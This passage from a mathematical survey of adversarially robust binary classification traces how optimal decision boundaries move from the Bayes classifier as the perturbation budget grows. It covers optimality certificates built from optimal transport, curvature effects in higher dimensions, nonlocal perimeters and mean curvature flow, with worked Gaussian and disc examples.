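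Their proof uses Gaussian isoperimetry, the fact that among all sets with a given probability under a Gaussian, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by ε. On the line, we take any classifier and replace the region it labels 0 with a half-line of the same probability under class 1, and the region it labels 1 with a half-line of the same probability under class 0. Neither replacement increases the adversary's successes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test between two distributions, implies that the two half-lines together cover the whole line. We can therefore trim them to meet at a single threshold, which only lowers the risk.

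According to the paper, it is unclear whether optimal transport could yield results for unequal classes. The shifted coupling does yield them for two classes, including under other norms and covariances. The isoperimetric argument has the advantage of replacing any classifier with a threshold that is at least as good both with and without the adversary. No classifier can therefore improve on the best trade-off between the two errors that thresholds offer. In this example, with ε = 0.5, the trade-off runs from the Bayes threshold, with errors of 0.112 without the adversary and 0.208 with it, to the threshold that is optimal against the adversary, with errors of 0.137 and 0.186.

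## A one-dimensional boundary followed from the Bayes classifier as the budget grows

In the Gaussian and uniform cases, one could guess both the classifier and the coupling from the shape of the densities. García Trillos and Murray instead start from the Bayes classifier, which needs no search, and work out how its boundary must move as the budget grows from zero. They then use the duality theorem to check that the resulting boundary is globally optimal.

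### From the first-order condition to a differential equation

Suppose that an optimal decision region at budget ε consists of finitely many intervals (a, b), and that all these intervals and the gaps between them are longer than 2ε. A small shift of one endpoint then changes the risk just as a shift of a single threshold does, and the adversary's gain and loss must again balance. Every right endpoint therefore satisfies the first-order condition, and every left endpoint satisfies its mirror image:

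w1·p1(b − ε) = w0·p0(b + ε) and w1·p1(a + ε) = w0·p0(a − ε)

The assumption about lengths loses no generality. Frank proves that when both classes have densities on the line, one can relabel any interval or gap of length 2ε or less in an optimal region without changing the risk. Some optimal region therefore has only intervals and gaps longer than 2ε, and its endpoints satisfy these equations at every budget where the densities are continuous.

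Now let b depend on ε and differentiate its equation:

w0·p0′(b + ε)·(db/dε + 1) = w1·p1′(b − ε)·(db/dε − 1)

Solving for the speed of the endpoint gives an ordinary differential equation:

db/dε = − [w0·p0′(b + ε) + w1·p1′(b − ε)] / [w0·p0′(b + ε) − w1·p1′(b − ε)]

The differential equation for each endpoint does not involve the others, so a standard numerical solver can trace each endpoint separately from its Bayes position. The first-order condition may have several solutions at a given budget, and solving the differential equation gives the one connected to the Bayes boundary.

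At ε = 0 the equation becomes simpler. Write p = w0·p0 + w1·p1 for the density of all the data and κ = w0·p0′(b) − w1·p1′(b) for the rate at which the two weighted densities separate at the boundary. Then

db/dε = − p′(b)/κ

At a right endpoint κ is positive, because class 1 is denser to the left and class 0 to the right, so the boundary starts to move towards lower data density. Shifting b by a small amount Δ raises the ordinary error by about κΔ²/2, because the weighted densities are equal at the Bayes boundary. The mass of correctly labelled data within ε of the boundary is about ε·p(b), and the shift changes it by about ε·p′(b)·Δ. The sum of the two changes is smallest at Δ = −ε·p′(b)/κ, which agrees with the differential equation.

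The equation also explains why some boundaries in earlier examples stayed within ε of the Bayes boundary and others did not. The speed is at most 1 exactly when the slopes p0′(b + ε) and p1′(b − ε) do not have the same sign. If both densities rise or both fall at those points, the boundary moves faster than the budget grows.

### An interval between two Gaussian classes

García Trillos and Murray's example has equally common classes, with class 1 following N(0, 1) and class 0 following N(2, 4). The optimal classifier gives label 1 inside an interval (a, b). Taking logarithms in the first-order condition gives a quadratic equation for the right endpoint,

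3b² + (4 − 10ε)b + 3ε² + 4ε − 4 − 8 ln 2 = 0

and changing the sign of ε gives the equation for a. The relevant roots are:

| Budget ε | Interval with label 1 | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the Bayes interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2.57, 1.24) | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.2 | (−3.10, 1.39) | 0.267 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | (−3.92, 1.68) | 0.327 | 0.346 |

The right endpoint lies between the two means, where the density of class 1 falls to the right and that of class 0 rises, so the slopes have opposite signs and the endpoint's initial speed is 0.73. At the left endpoint both densities rise to the right, and the endpoint moves left at an initial speed of 2.60. This movement has little effect on the risk because both densities are low there.

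The risk at first grows at a rate equal to the sum of the data densities at the two endpoints. The density is 0.186 at the right endpoint and 0.015 at the left, so a budget of 0.2 should add about 0.040 to the risk, which matches the table. Pydi and Jog's theorem already certifies the intervals at every budget because these classes are Gaussian, but other densities require a new certificate.

### When the path is provably optimal

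García Trillos and Murray make three assumptions about the densities:

- **Smoothness.** p0 and p1 have continuous derivatives on the whole line.
- **Finitely many crossings.** Only finitely many points t satisfy w0·p0(t) = w1·p1(t) > 0.
- **Different slopes at each crossing.** At each such point, w0·p0′(t) ≠ w1·p1′(t).

If the classes are mixtures of finitely many Gaussians, all three conditions hold for almost every choice of means and variances. The condition on slopes rules out densities that touch without crossing. It also keeps κ away from zero, so every endpoint starts at a finite speed.

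When a density jumps, the optimal threshold may not be unique. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the probability of label 1 is 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes boundary is at zero, but for any positive ε up to 1/3, every threshold between −ε and ε is optimal. The densities are flat on both sides of the jump, so the differential equation gives 0/0 and does not single out one of these thresholds.

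Under the three assumptions, García Trillos and Murray prove that there is some ε0 > 0 such that, for every ε from 0 to ε0, the region whose endpoints solve the differential equations, starting from the Bayes endpoints, has an optimality certificate. The proof uses the slope condition at every finite endpoint, so it does not cover endpoints where both densities are zero, which the assumptions as stated allow.

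### The certifying plan

The proof builds the coupling explicitly. García Trillos and Murray couple the labelled data with a label-swapped copy of the data, but the steps are easier to follow as a partial coupling of the two classes. At a right endpoint b, the classifier assigns label 1 on the left. The vulnerable inputs near b are class 0 inputs up to b + ε and class 1 inputs from b − ε onwards.

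1. **Match mass to the left of the endpoint.** Let r be the largest number below b − ε for which class 1 has as much weighted mass between r and b − ε as class 0 has between r and b + ε. Pair these two pieces in order. Every pair joins a safe input of class 1 to a vulnerable input of class 0.
2. **Match mass to the right.** Let s be the smallest number above b + ε for which class 1 has as much weighted mass between b − ε and s as class 0 has between b + ε and s. Pair these pieces in order too. Here the class-1 inputs are vulnerable and the class-0 inputs are safe.
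3. **Repeat for left endpoints.** The construction is the mirror image.
4. **Deal with the rest.** The zones from r to s now have no unmatched mass. Outside them, pair the two classes in place wherever both have mass. This leaves some class 1 inside the region with label 1 and some class 0 outside it. Pair these leftovers in any way, at a cost of 1 per unit.
5. **Add up the cost.** Compare the total with the risk of the classifier.

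Steps 1 and 2 work only if no pair is more than 2ε apart, and this is where the first-order condition and the slope condition come in. By the first-order condition, the weighted density of class 1 at b − ε equals that of class 0 at b + ε. By the slope condition and the continuity of the derivatives, w0·p0′ is larger than w1·p1′ throughout a neighbourhood of the Bayes endpoint, even when we evaluate the two slopes at different points. If we move left from b − ε and b + ε by the same distance u, class 1 is therefore the denser one:

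w0·p0(b + ε − u) < w1·p1(b − ε − u)

Counting leftwards, class 1 accumulates mass faster from b − ε than class 0 does from b + ε, so the class-0 partner of an input t lies to the left of t + 2ε. The partner also lies to the right of t because, until the count reaches r, class 0 has more mass between t and b + ε than class 1 has between t and b − ε. To the right of the endpoint, the inequality reverses, and the same argument shows that the paired inputs there are also within 2ε of each other.

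As with the five-region coupling, the plan fails if b does not satisfy the first-order condition. The proof also uses this condition to show that r and s exist. Adding their defining equations shows that the two classes have equal total mass between r and s.

In the Gaussian example at ε = 0.2, the zone around the right endpoint runs from 0.50 to 2.09. Its left half pairs 0.097 of the data from each class, and its right half pairs 0.049. For instance, a class-1 input at 1 is paired with a class-0 input at 1.37, which is within 2ε = 0.4 of it. The zone around the left endpoint runs from −3.67 to −2.09.

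To add up the cost, let U be the mass of class 1 that has no close partner. All of it lies between the zones, inside the region with label 1, and the equations for r and its mirror image turn it into

U = w1·p1(A^−ε) − w0·p0(A^ε)

The matched mass is w1 − U, which equals R_ε(A). In the example, U is 0.233, so the matched mass is 0.5 − 0.233 = 0.267, the risk in the table. The same count gives the label-swap coupling a cost of 2U + w0 − w1, as the duality theorem for unequal classes requires.

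The published formulas for the final coupling contain a slip. They attach label 0 to pairs whose first member comes from class 1, and label 1 to those whose first member comes from class 0. The first marginal of these pieces therefore belongs to the label-swapped copy of the distribution, but the last piece, which keeps the remaining mass in place, subtracts it from the original distribution. Exchanging the labels in the earlier pieces makes the marginals agree. The cost is symmetric in the labels, so the theorem is unaffected.

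### How the certificate breaks down

The proof works in a small neighbourhood of each Bayes endpoint, so it guarantees only that some positive ε0 exists. The slope condition is stronger than necessary, because the plan remains valid as long as every pair stays within 2ε and the zones do not overlap. A failure of either requirement indicates a better classifier.

Suppose first that in the right half of a zone, the ordered pairing sends a class-1 input at t to a partner beyond t + 2ε. Then class 1 has more mass between b − ε and t than class 0 has between b + ε and t + 2ε. Moving the endpoint from b to t + ε would protect exactly this class-1 mass and expose exactly this class-0 mass, and so lower the risk, provided the moved endpoint stays far enough from neighbouring endpoints. The endpoint should then jump to a new position, but the differential equation cannot produce a jump.

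Overlapping zones mean that the optimal region has the wrong number of intervals. Consider a gap with label 0 between a right endpoint b and the next left endpoint a. Relabelling the whole gap as 1 exposes the class-0 inputs between b + ε and a − ε and protects the class-1 inputs between b − ε and a + ε. The gap is worth keeping only if

w0·p0 on (b + ε, a − ε) > w1·p1 on (b − ε, a + ε)

The equations for the outer cuts imply that the difference between the two sides is the surplus of class 0 between the two zones. This difference reaches zero exactly when the zones meet. At that budget, the classifiers with and without the gap have the same risk, and at larger budgets the classifier without the gap has lower risk. The intervals on either side of the gap then merge. If two zones meet inside an interval with label 1, the interval disappears for the same reason.

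García Trillos and Murray remark that one can detect the end of the construction in this way. Their formula compares the inner cut of one endpoint with the outer cut of the next. But the outer cuts meet first, so the formula is probably missing a tilde, which marks outer cuts in their notation.

A Gaussian example shows how early this can happen. Let class 0 follow N(0, 1) and make up 40% of the data, and let class 1 follow N(0, 4) and make up 60%. All three assumptions hold. The Bayes classifier gives label 0 between −0.88 and 0.88, and the first-order condition moves the endpoints outwards to ±b, where

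b = [5ε + √(16ε² + 24 ln(4/3))] / 3

| Budget ε | Boundary ±b | Zone around b | Adversarial risk | Risk of labelling everything 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.88 | only the point 0.88 | 0.356 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | ±0.96 | 0.30 to 1.44 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | ±1.05 | 0.03 to 1.69 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | ±1.25 | no valid zone | 0.436 | 0.400 |

The zones around b and −b meet at 0 when ε is about 0.106. Up to that budget, all pairs stay within 2ε, so the plan certifies the classifier. At that budget, all of class 0 has close partners, so the matched mass is 0.4. A larger budget cannot reduce the matched mass, so the classifier that labels everything 1, which has risk 0.4, is optimal at this budget and every larger one. The largest possible ε0 in this example is therefore about 0.106.

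Just before this happens, the gap is more than 2 units wide, and it disappears all at once. The optimal adversarial risk passes through 0.4 without a jump, but the ordinary error of the optimal classifier jumps from 0.358 to 0.400. The solution of the differential equation continues smoothly. At ε = 0.2, its endpoints still pass the first- and second-order tests, even though its risk is higher than that of the constant classifier.

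The example also contradicts a claim by Frank. She says that the interval from this formula is the only optimal classifier at every budget, for any weights that make the narrower class denser at the centre. Her claim holds when the narrower class is at least as common as the wider one, but not for the weights 0.4 and 0.6.

A zone can also reach the end of the data. In Frank's example with densities (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, the zone around the threshold is centred at 1/3 and has half-width (2/3)·√(2(2ε + ε²)), so it reaches the right end of the data, at 1, when ε = √(3/2) − 1, or about 0.225. This is the budget above which the constant classifier had the lower risk in the earlier comparison.

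### How quickly the zones grow

Near a Bayes endpoint, the surplus of one weighted density over the other grows linearly with distance, at the rate κ. A zone must extend far enough for this surplus to offset the mass that the adversary exposes, which is about ε·p(b). This makes its half-width approximately

√(2ε·p(b)/κ)

The half-width grows with the square root of the budget, so even a small budget produces a wide zone. In the example with weights 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.126 as the budget at which the zones meet; the exact value is 0.106. The formula provides a quick estimate of when the number of intervals will change, but no guarantee, because it treats the densities as straight lines near the boundary.

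*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* gives a lower bound with the same scaling for uniformly distributed inputs. Suppose that, within a stretch of the line, the probability of label 1 is above ½ on one part and below ½ on another, that both parts have width about h, and that the probability differs from ½ by about h. A classifier that gives the whole stretch one label adds ordinary error of order h². A classifier that uses both labels there has a boundary, so the adversary can change its output on a mass of order ε. Every classifier incurs a loss of at least a constant times the smaller of h² and ε. When h is much smaller than √ε, giving the whole stretch one label therefore results in a smaller loss than using both.

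### Later work on changes in the number of intervals

García Trillos and Murray note that one could calculate a safe range of budgets by tracking the constants in their proof. The range would depend on the sizes of the densities and their derivatives, and on the difference in slopes at the crossings. No such general formula seems to have appeared since, but later papers describe what can happen as the budget grows.

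Frank's paper summarises work in progress from 2022 by Aiken, Brewer and colleagues, titled *A primal-dual method for tracking topological changes in optimal adversarial classification*. Under suitable assumptions, they find that an optimal region can change discontinuously in only three ways: two components merge, a component disappears, or an endpoint jumps. Failures of the certifying plan indicate these same changes. After a merger or a disappearance, the remaining endpoints can continue to follow their own differential equations, because these do not depend on the removed endpoints, but the new region still needs its own certificate.

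Frank proves that the number of pieces cannot grow with the budget if the data fill an interval and both classes occur throughout it. An interval with label 1 is worth keeping only if its safe class-1 mass exceeds the class-0 mass it exposes. At a smaller budget the same interval has more safe mass and exposes less class-0 mass, so an interval worth keeping at a large budget would have been worth adding at a smaller one. She also proves that no piece at the larger budget can lie entirely inside a piece that had the opposite label at the smaller budget, unless both constant classifiers are optimal at the smaller budget.

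A piece can stop affecting the adversarial risk while it still affects the ordinary error. In another of Frank's examples, class 0 has weighted density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class 1 has weighted density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. From ε = 1/8 onwards, labelling everything 1 is optimal. But between ε = 1/8 and ε = 1/4, the labels from −1/4 + ε to 1/4 − ε have no effect on the adversarial risk, and setting them all to 0 lowers the ordinary error by (1 − 4ε)/10. Frank's paper gives this saving as (2/5)(1 − 4ε), but at ε = 1/8 that would be 0.2, twice the total mass of class 0.

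Other results bound how far the boundary can be from its Bayes position. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) shows that, for any distance, some optimal classifier stays within that distance of the Bayes classifier whenever the budget ε is below a threshold ε0 that depends on the distance. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, sharpen this to a rate. If the weighted densities separate at least linearly at the Bayes boundary, and the boundary is smooth enough, every optimal classifier stays within a constant times ε of the Bayes classifier on any bounded region. In one dimension the boundary consists of separate points, so the smoothness condition holds automatically.

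This constant depends on the densities and can be large. In the example with weights 0.4 and 0.6, the optimal classifier at ε = 0.106 gives label 1 to the point 0, which is 0.88 away from the nearest point that the Bayes classifier labels 1. The constant must therefore be at least 8, although the endpoints initially move at a speed of only 5/3.

One step in the proof by Morris and colleagues does give a budget up to which a given gap is guaranteed to remain. They take a supposedly optimal region, remove a ball from it, and show that the risk falls if class 0 is sufficiently dense there. On the line, we stretch an interval of half-width r about its center until its half-width is r + 2ε. If the weighted density of class 0 at every point of the original interval is more than 1 + 2ε/r times the weighted density of class 1 at the corresponding stretched point, then every optimal classifier gives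 label 0 to the original interval, apart from a set of length zero. In the same example, an interval of half-width 0.54 around 0 passes this test for budgets up to about 0.058, so the gap remains at least until then. The certifying plan shows that it remains until 0.106.

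## Curved boundaries in higher dimensions

So far, every certificate in more than one dimension has been for either a finite sample or a flat boundary. When a boundary curves, the strip of inputs that the adversary can push across it has more volume on one side than on the other, which changes where the best boundary lies. García Trillos and Murray work out this effect for a Euclidean adversary. They also extend their one-dimensional optimality theorem to this setting, but they assume that the boundary moves smoothly as the adversary's budget grows, and nobody seems to have proved that it does in general.

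### The first-order condition with curvature

Suppose a classifier in the plane gives label 1 inside a disc of radius r and label 0 outside. The adversary can cause errors on class 0 out to radius r + ε and on class 1 from radius r − ε outwards. If the disc grows slightly, the adversary gains a thin ring of class-0 inputs at r + ε and loses a thin ring of class-1 inputs at r − ε. The outer ring is longer than the boundary by a factor of 1 + ε/r, and the inner ring is shorter by a factor of 1 − ε/r. With the densities written as functions of the radius, gain and loss balance when

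w1·p1(r − ε)·(1 − ε/r) = w0·p0(r + ε)·(1 + ε/r)

The general condition has the same form. At a point x of a smooth boundary in d dimensions, let ν be the unit vector that points straight out of the decision region. Let k_1, …, k_{d−1} be the principal curvatures, which are the reciprocals of the radii of the circles that best fit the boundary in d − 1 perpendicular directions. They are positive where the region bulges outwards, negative where it is dented, and zero where it is flat. Pushing a small patch of boundary outwards by ε multiplies its area by the product of the factors 1 + εk_i, so the condition is

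w1·p1(x − εν)·∏(1 − εk_i) = w0·p0(x + εν)·∏(1 + εk_i)

García Trillos and Murray prove this for any boundary smooth enough that every point within 2ε of it has a single nearest boundary point. For a flat boundary, the condition reduces to the one-dimensional condition along the normal.

Even slight curvature matters in high dimensions because the factors multiply. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the two products differ by a factor of (1.01/0.99)^99, or about 7.2. The weighted density of class 1 just inside the best boundary must then be about seven times that of class 0 just outside it.

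### Which way the boundary moves

To find the initial speed, suppose that a small budget ε moves the boundary point by vε along the normal, and expand the condition to first order. As on the line, let p be the density of all the data and κ the rate at which the two weighted densities separate across the Bayes boundary, now measured along ν, so that κ = (w0∇p0 − w1∇p1)·ν. Let H be the sum of the principal curvatures. Three effects change the difference between the right and left sides of the condition. Moving the point contributes κvε, evaluating the densities a distance ε to either side contributes ε∇p·ν, and the area factors contribute εpH. These must sum to zero, so

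v = − (∇p·ν + p·H)/κ

García Trillos and Murray's published formula has the opposite sign in the denominator, which would make bulges grow. The sign used here matches the condition in their theorem and their disc example.

The first term moves the boundary towards lower data density, as in one dimension. The second pulls bulges in and fills dents, which shortens the boundary. A surface that moves at a speed equal to its total curvature H follows mean curvature flow, a standard geometric process that smooths surfaces. García Trillos and Murray simulate the initial equation for two interlocking classes, each made up of two Gaussians in the plane, whose Bayes boundary is S-shaped. The simulated boundaries look almost the same as under plain mean curvature flow, because the total density varies little in that example.

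The exact equation is much harder at positive budgets. While each endpoint on the line had its own ordinary differential equation, the speed of a boundary point in higher dimensions depends on how the normal and the curvatures change with the budget, and those changes depend on how neighbouring points move. García Trillos and Murray describe the result as a nonlocal partial differential equation that appears difficult to solve.

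### A conditional optimality theorem

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evolution equation has a smooth solution over some range of budgets. More precisely, a twice continuously differentiable and invertible map carries the Bayes boundary to the new boundary at each budget.
- Both class densities have bounded first and second derivatives.
- κ is at least some constant c0 > 0 along the entire Bayes boundary.

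Under these assumptions, the region that the equation traces out is globally optimal for all sufficiently small ε.

The proof reduces the problem to many one-dimensional ones. Through each point z of the new boundary, draw the line at right angles to the boundary, and let t be the distance along it, negative inside the region. Near the boundary these lines do not cross, so each nearby input lies on exactly one of them. The lines spread apart on the outside of a bulge, so a short piece of line at distance t represents more volume than one at the boundary. The weighted density of class j along the line, for j = 0 or 1, is therefore

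q_j(t) = w_j·p_j(z + tν)·∏(1 + t·k_i)

In terms of these densities, the first-order condition, including its curvature factors, is q1(−ε) = q0(ε), the same condition as for a single endpoint on a line. The slope condition also carries over. The area factors add a curvature term to the slope of each q_j, but these terms nearly cancel because the two weighted densities are nearly equal close to the Bayes boundary.

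The one-dimensional certifying plan then works on every line. Two inputs on the same line are exactly as far apart as their values of t, so inside the zones the plan never pairs inputs more than 2ε apart. Outside the zones, it pairs the classes in place wherever both have mass. Summed over all the lines, the matched mass equals the classifier's risk.

One step in the published proof is too brief. It checks the slopes only at distances of order ε from the boundary, but the zones of the one-dimensional plan extend to a distance of order √ε. The argument still holds because √ε tends to zero as ε does.

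The first assumption is the serious one. García Trillos and Murray suspect that the slope condition is enough to guarantee a smooth solution for a short range of budgets, but they leave the proof open. Smooth densities alone do not guarantee one. If one class has Gaussians at two opposite corners of a square and the other class has Gaussians at the other two, the Bayes boundary is two crossing lines and has no normal where they cross. The slope condition also fails there because κ would be zero.

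The third assumption is also more restrictive than it looks. For two Gaussian classes in the plane with the same covariance, the Bayes boundary is a straight line, and both densities tend to zero far out along it. So κ also tends to zero, and no constant c0 exists. The theorem therefore does not cover this case, even though the shifted coupling certifies the boundary at every budget. The S-shaped example is excluded for the same reason.

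### A disc that shrinks and then disappears

García Trillos and Murray isolate the effect of curvature with an example that can be solved completely in the plane. Inputs are uniform on the unit disc, and an input at distance s from the centre has label 0 with probability s. The weighted densities are s/π for class 0 and (1 − s)/π for class 1, so class 0 makes up 2/3 of the data. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 within distance 1/2 of the centre and has error 1/4.

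The total density is constant, so only curvature moves the boundary. At radius 1/2 we have H = 2, p = 1/π and κ = 2/π, which gives v = −1, so the disc's radius initially shrinks as fast as the budget grows. In d dimensions, the same setup initially gives v = −(d − 1).

For a disc of radius r, the first-order condition becomes (r − ε)(1 − r + ε) = (r + ε)². This is a quadratic equation, and its larger root is

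r = (1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²))/4

The smaller root is a local maximum of the risk. As long as r + ε is at most 1 and r is at least ε, the adversarial risk of a disc is

R_ε = 1/3 + (2/3)(r + ε)³ + (2/3)(r − ε)³ − (r − ε)²

| Budget ε | Stationary radius | Its adversarial risk | Risk of the Bayes disc | Risk of "always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 0.05 | 0.437 | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.333 |
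| 0.08 | 0.377 | 0.326 | 0.336 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.333 |

The constant classifier has lower risk than the stationary disc once ε exceeds about 0.089, where the disc's radius is 0.35. The formula continues to give a stationary disc until ε = (√2 − 1)/4, about 0.104, and that disc has lower risk than slightly larger or smaller discs.

To certify the disc at ε = 0.05, we pair inputs along rays from the centre, which are the normal lines of every circle around it. Class 1 is safe up to radius 0.387 and class 0 is safe from 0.487 outwards. The plan has four parts:

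| Class-1 radii | Class-0 radii | Pairing | Paired mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.220 | 0 to 0.220 | in place | 0.007 |
| 0.220 to 0.387 | 0.220 to 0.487 | in order | 0.070 |
| 0.387 to 0.697 | 0.487 to 0.697 | in order | 0.149 |
| 0.697 to 1 | 0.697 to 1 | in place | 0.073 |

No two paired inputs are more than 0.1 apart. The masses sum to 0.299, which equals the risk of the disc, so no region of any shape has a lower risk. All unpaired class-1 inputs lie within 0.220 of the centre. This radius shrinks as the budget grows and reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.089. The plan certifies that the disc is optimal at every budget up to that point.

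At ε = 0.1, the classifier to certify is "always 0". Its risk is the whole of class 1, so the certificate must give every class-1 input a class-0 partner within 0.2. Working outwards from the centre, pair a class-1 input at radius s with a class-0 input at the radius t that encloses the same mass:

s² − (2/3)s³ = (2/3)t³

The radii s and t are equal at 3/4. Below that, t exceeds s by at most 0.178, at s ≈ 0.26, so every pair is close enough. Beyond 3/4, class 0 is denser than class 1, so each class-1 input can be paired with a class-0 input at the same position. All of class 1 is therefore paired, so the matched mass is 1/3 and the constant classifier is optimal.

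We can also check this group by group. The class 1 points within radius b have mass b² − (2/3)b³, and the class 0 points within distance 0.2 of them have mass (2/3)(b + 0.2)³, which is larger by at least 0.005 for every b. If 2ε falls below 0.178, some group has too few possible partners, which is why the switch happens at ε = 0.089.

The same reduction works whenever both classes are rotationally symmetric about a common centre and the adversary is Euclidean. Expanding a spherical shell by ε gives another shell, so finding the best shells and finding the best pairing along rays are dual forms of the same one-dimensional problem, and by duality their optimal values agree. Without this symmetry, a curved boundary generally needs its own transport plan.

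### The adversary as a penalty on boundary length

The shrinking of the disc can be interpreted as the effect of an approximate penalty on long boundaries, especially those that pass through dense data. Adversarial risk is the ordinary error plus the mass of correctly labelled data within ε of the boundary. For a small budget, this data fills a strip of width ε on each side, with class 0 outside the region and class 1 inside. Its mass is therefore about ε times the length of the boundary (its area, in higher dimensions), with each piece weighted by the data density p.

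García Trillos and Murray show that minimising the ordinary error plus this penalty gives the same initial speed v. For the disc, the penalty is 2rε, and the best radius is (1 + √(1 − 8ε))/4. At ε = 0.05 this is 0.444, compared with 0.437 for the adversarial problem. The constant classifier becomes better than the disc at ε ≈ 0.094 in the penalised problem and at ε ≈ 0.089 in the adversarial one. The penalised problem is a good approximation at small budgets, but solving it does not certify that a classifier is optimal for the adversarial problem.

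Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, make the connection exact at every budget by changing the definition of length. Their nonlocal perimeter is the mass of the correctly labelled strip divided by ε:

Per_ε(A) = (1/ε)·[w0·p0(points outside A within ε of it) + w1·p1(points of A within ε of A^c)]

By this definition, R_ε(A) equals the ordinary error plus ε·Per_ε(A). Per_ε behaves like a perimeter. For any two regions, the perimeters of their union and intersection add up to no more than the perimeters of the regions themselves. The union and intersection of two optimal regions are therefore also optimal, and there is a smallest and a largest optimal region.

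The same property makes the problem convex once we allow soft classifiers, which give each point a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. The level sets of an optimal soft classifier yield optimal regions, so allowing soft classifiers does not change the minimum risk. In a convex problem every local minimum is global, so the misleading disc at ε = 0.1 cannot be a local minimum among soft classifiers. It is a local minimum among discs, and small changes to the position of its boundary do not reduce the risk. But lowering the value inside it from 1 to 1 − u changes the risk to (1 − u)·0.341 + u·0.333, which is below 0.341 for any positive u.

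These results describe the set of optimal classifiers, but they do not identify a particular region as optimal. The paper also proves that, for a Euclidean adversary with any positive budget, some optimal region has a boundary that is locally the graph of a differentiable function, even if the Bayes boundary has corners. The gradient of this function is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/3. García Trillos and Murray's theorem requires more smoothness, because curvature involves a second derivative. In 2026, Morris and colleagues described the regularity of optimal regions as poorly understood in general.

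*Nonlocal perimeters and variations* (2025) shows that, if class 0 occurs everywhere, a region's nonlocal perimeter splits into separate contributions exactly when the region splits into parts at least 2ε apart. One can then decide for each part separately whether keeping it lowers the risk, but this does not determine the best parts.

### Limits as the budget shrinks

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, study the limit as ε tends to zero. They prove that the nonlocal perimeter converges to an ordinary weighted one, in a sense strong enough to carry over to minimisation problems. If the densities are continuous, the weight is p. Where both densities jump, the weight can also depend on which side of the boundary has label 1. Under an extra condition on the Bayes classifier, optimal adversarial classifiers have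 a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier of least perimeter. So when several classifiers tie without an adversary, even a very weak adversary can break the tie.

A certificate shows that the extra condition cannot be dropped. In one of Bungert and Stinson's examples, inputs lie between −2 and 2. Class 0 has weighted density 3/16 to the left of −1, class 1 has 5/16 to the right of 1, and both have 2/16 in between. Every threshold from −1 to 1, with label 1 on its right, is a Bayes classifier. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 for the threshold at −1 and 4/16 for all the others, so the limiting problem selects −1. The threshold at 0 has adversarial risk (1 + ε)/4 for every small ε. Pairing class-0 inputs with class-1 inputs 2ε to their right matches a mass of exactly (1 + ε)/4, so the threshold at 0 is globally optimal for each such ε. Optimal classifiers therefore need not approach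 the threshold at −1, and the example cannot satisfy the theorem's condition.

When the Bayes classifier is unique, optimal regions approach it as the budget ε shrinks. Morris and Murray proved this convergence in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* and also obtained a first rate under stronger assumptions. On any bounded part of the d-dimensional space, the distance between the optimal and Bayes regions is at most a constant times ε^(1/(d+2)). In 100 dimensions, halving this bound requires dividing ε by 2^102.

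For smooth Bayes boundaries, Morris and colleagues proved a linear rate, which removes the dimension from the exponent. They also show that if the Bayes boundary has corners, the distance is at most of order √ε. They again explain this by a balance between error and boundary length. Rounding off a corner at scale r in the plane shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the adversarial risk by about εr. It also mislabels an area of order r², where the weighted densities differ by about r, so the ordinary error rises by about r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε.

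For smooth boundaries, a heuristic argument uses García Trillos and Murray's first-order condition. At the point of the optimal region farthest from the Bayes region, the boundary cannot curve sharply inward. The curvature factors then force the two weighted densities to be nearly equal there, which can happen only near the Bayes boundary. This argument assumes that the optimal boundary is smooth, so the full proof avoids curvature and instead compares the optimal region with one from which a ball has been cut out.

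The comparison with a ball also extends the earlier one-dimensional test for labels that every optimal classifier must assign. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r replaces the interval, and the required density ratio rises from 1 + 2ε/r to (1 + 2ε/r)^d. In the disc example at ε = 0.05, the test guarantees label 1 within 0.29 of the centre, whereas the certified disc has radius 0.437. The test fails for every ball around the centre once ε exceeds about 0.059. In high dimensions, the required ratio is close to 1 only if r is much larger than 2εd, so the test gives little information about small features of the boundary.

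Morris and colleagues extend both rates to classifiers optimised on finite samples, with high probability, provided the samples fill the space densely. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the √ε bound needs about 10^15 samples and the linear bound more than 10^20. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* studies how the geometry of the boundary affects the best learning rates. Such learning rates bound how far a classifier is from the best one on average over samples, but they do not certify any particular boundary.

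Mean curvature flow appears rigorously only after a change to the problem. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, replace the single optimisation at budget ε with a sequence of them. Starting from the Bayes classifier, each step looks for a region with a small nonlocal perimeter that does not differ much from the previous region. A disagreement costs more the farther it lies from the previous boundary. Without this dependence on distance, a smooth starting region would never move when ε is small. As ε shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε, the regions follow a weighted mean curvature flow for as long as that flow stays smooth. Its outward speed is

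− (∇p·ν + p·H)/p

This has the same numerator as the initial speed v for the original problem, but the denominator is p instead of κ. For uniform data, a disc of radius 1/2 would start to shrink at speed 2 and vanish at time 1/8. The optimal disc in the example above starts at speed 1 and is replaced by the constant classifier at ε ≈ 0.089. The flow therefore describes how repeated adversarial training smooths a boundary, but its regions are not in general the optimal classifiers for any single budget. The convergence theorem also provides no coupling that could certify them as optimal.

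## Classifiers found by minimising a convex loss

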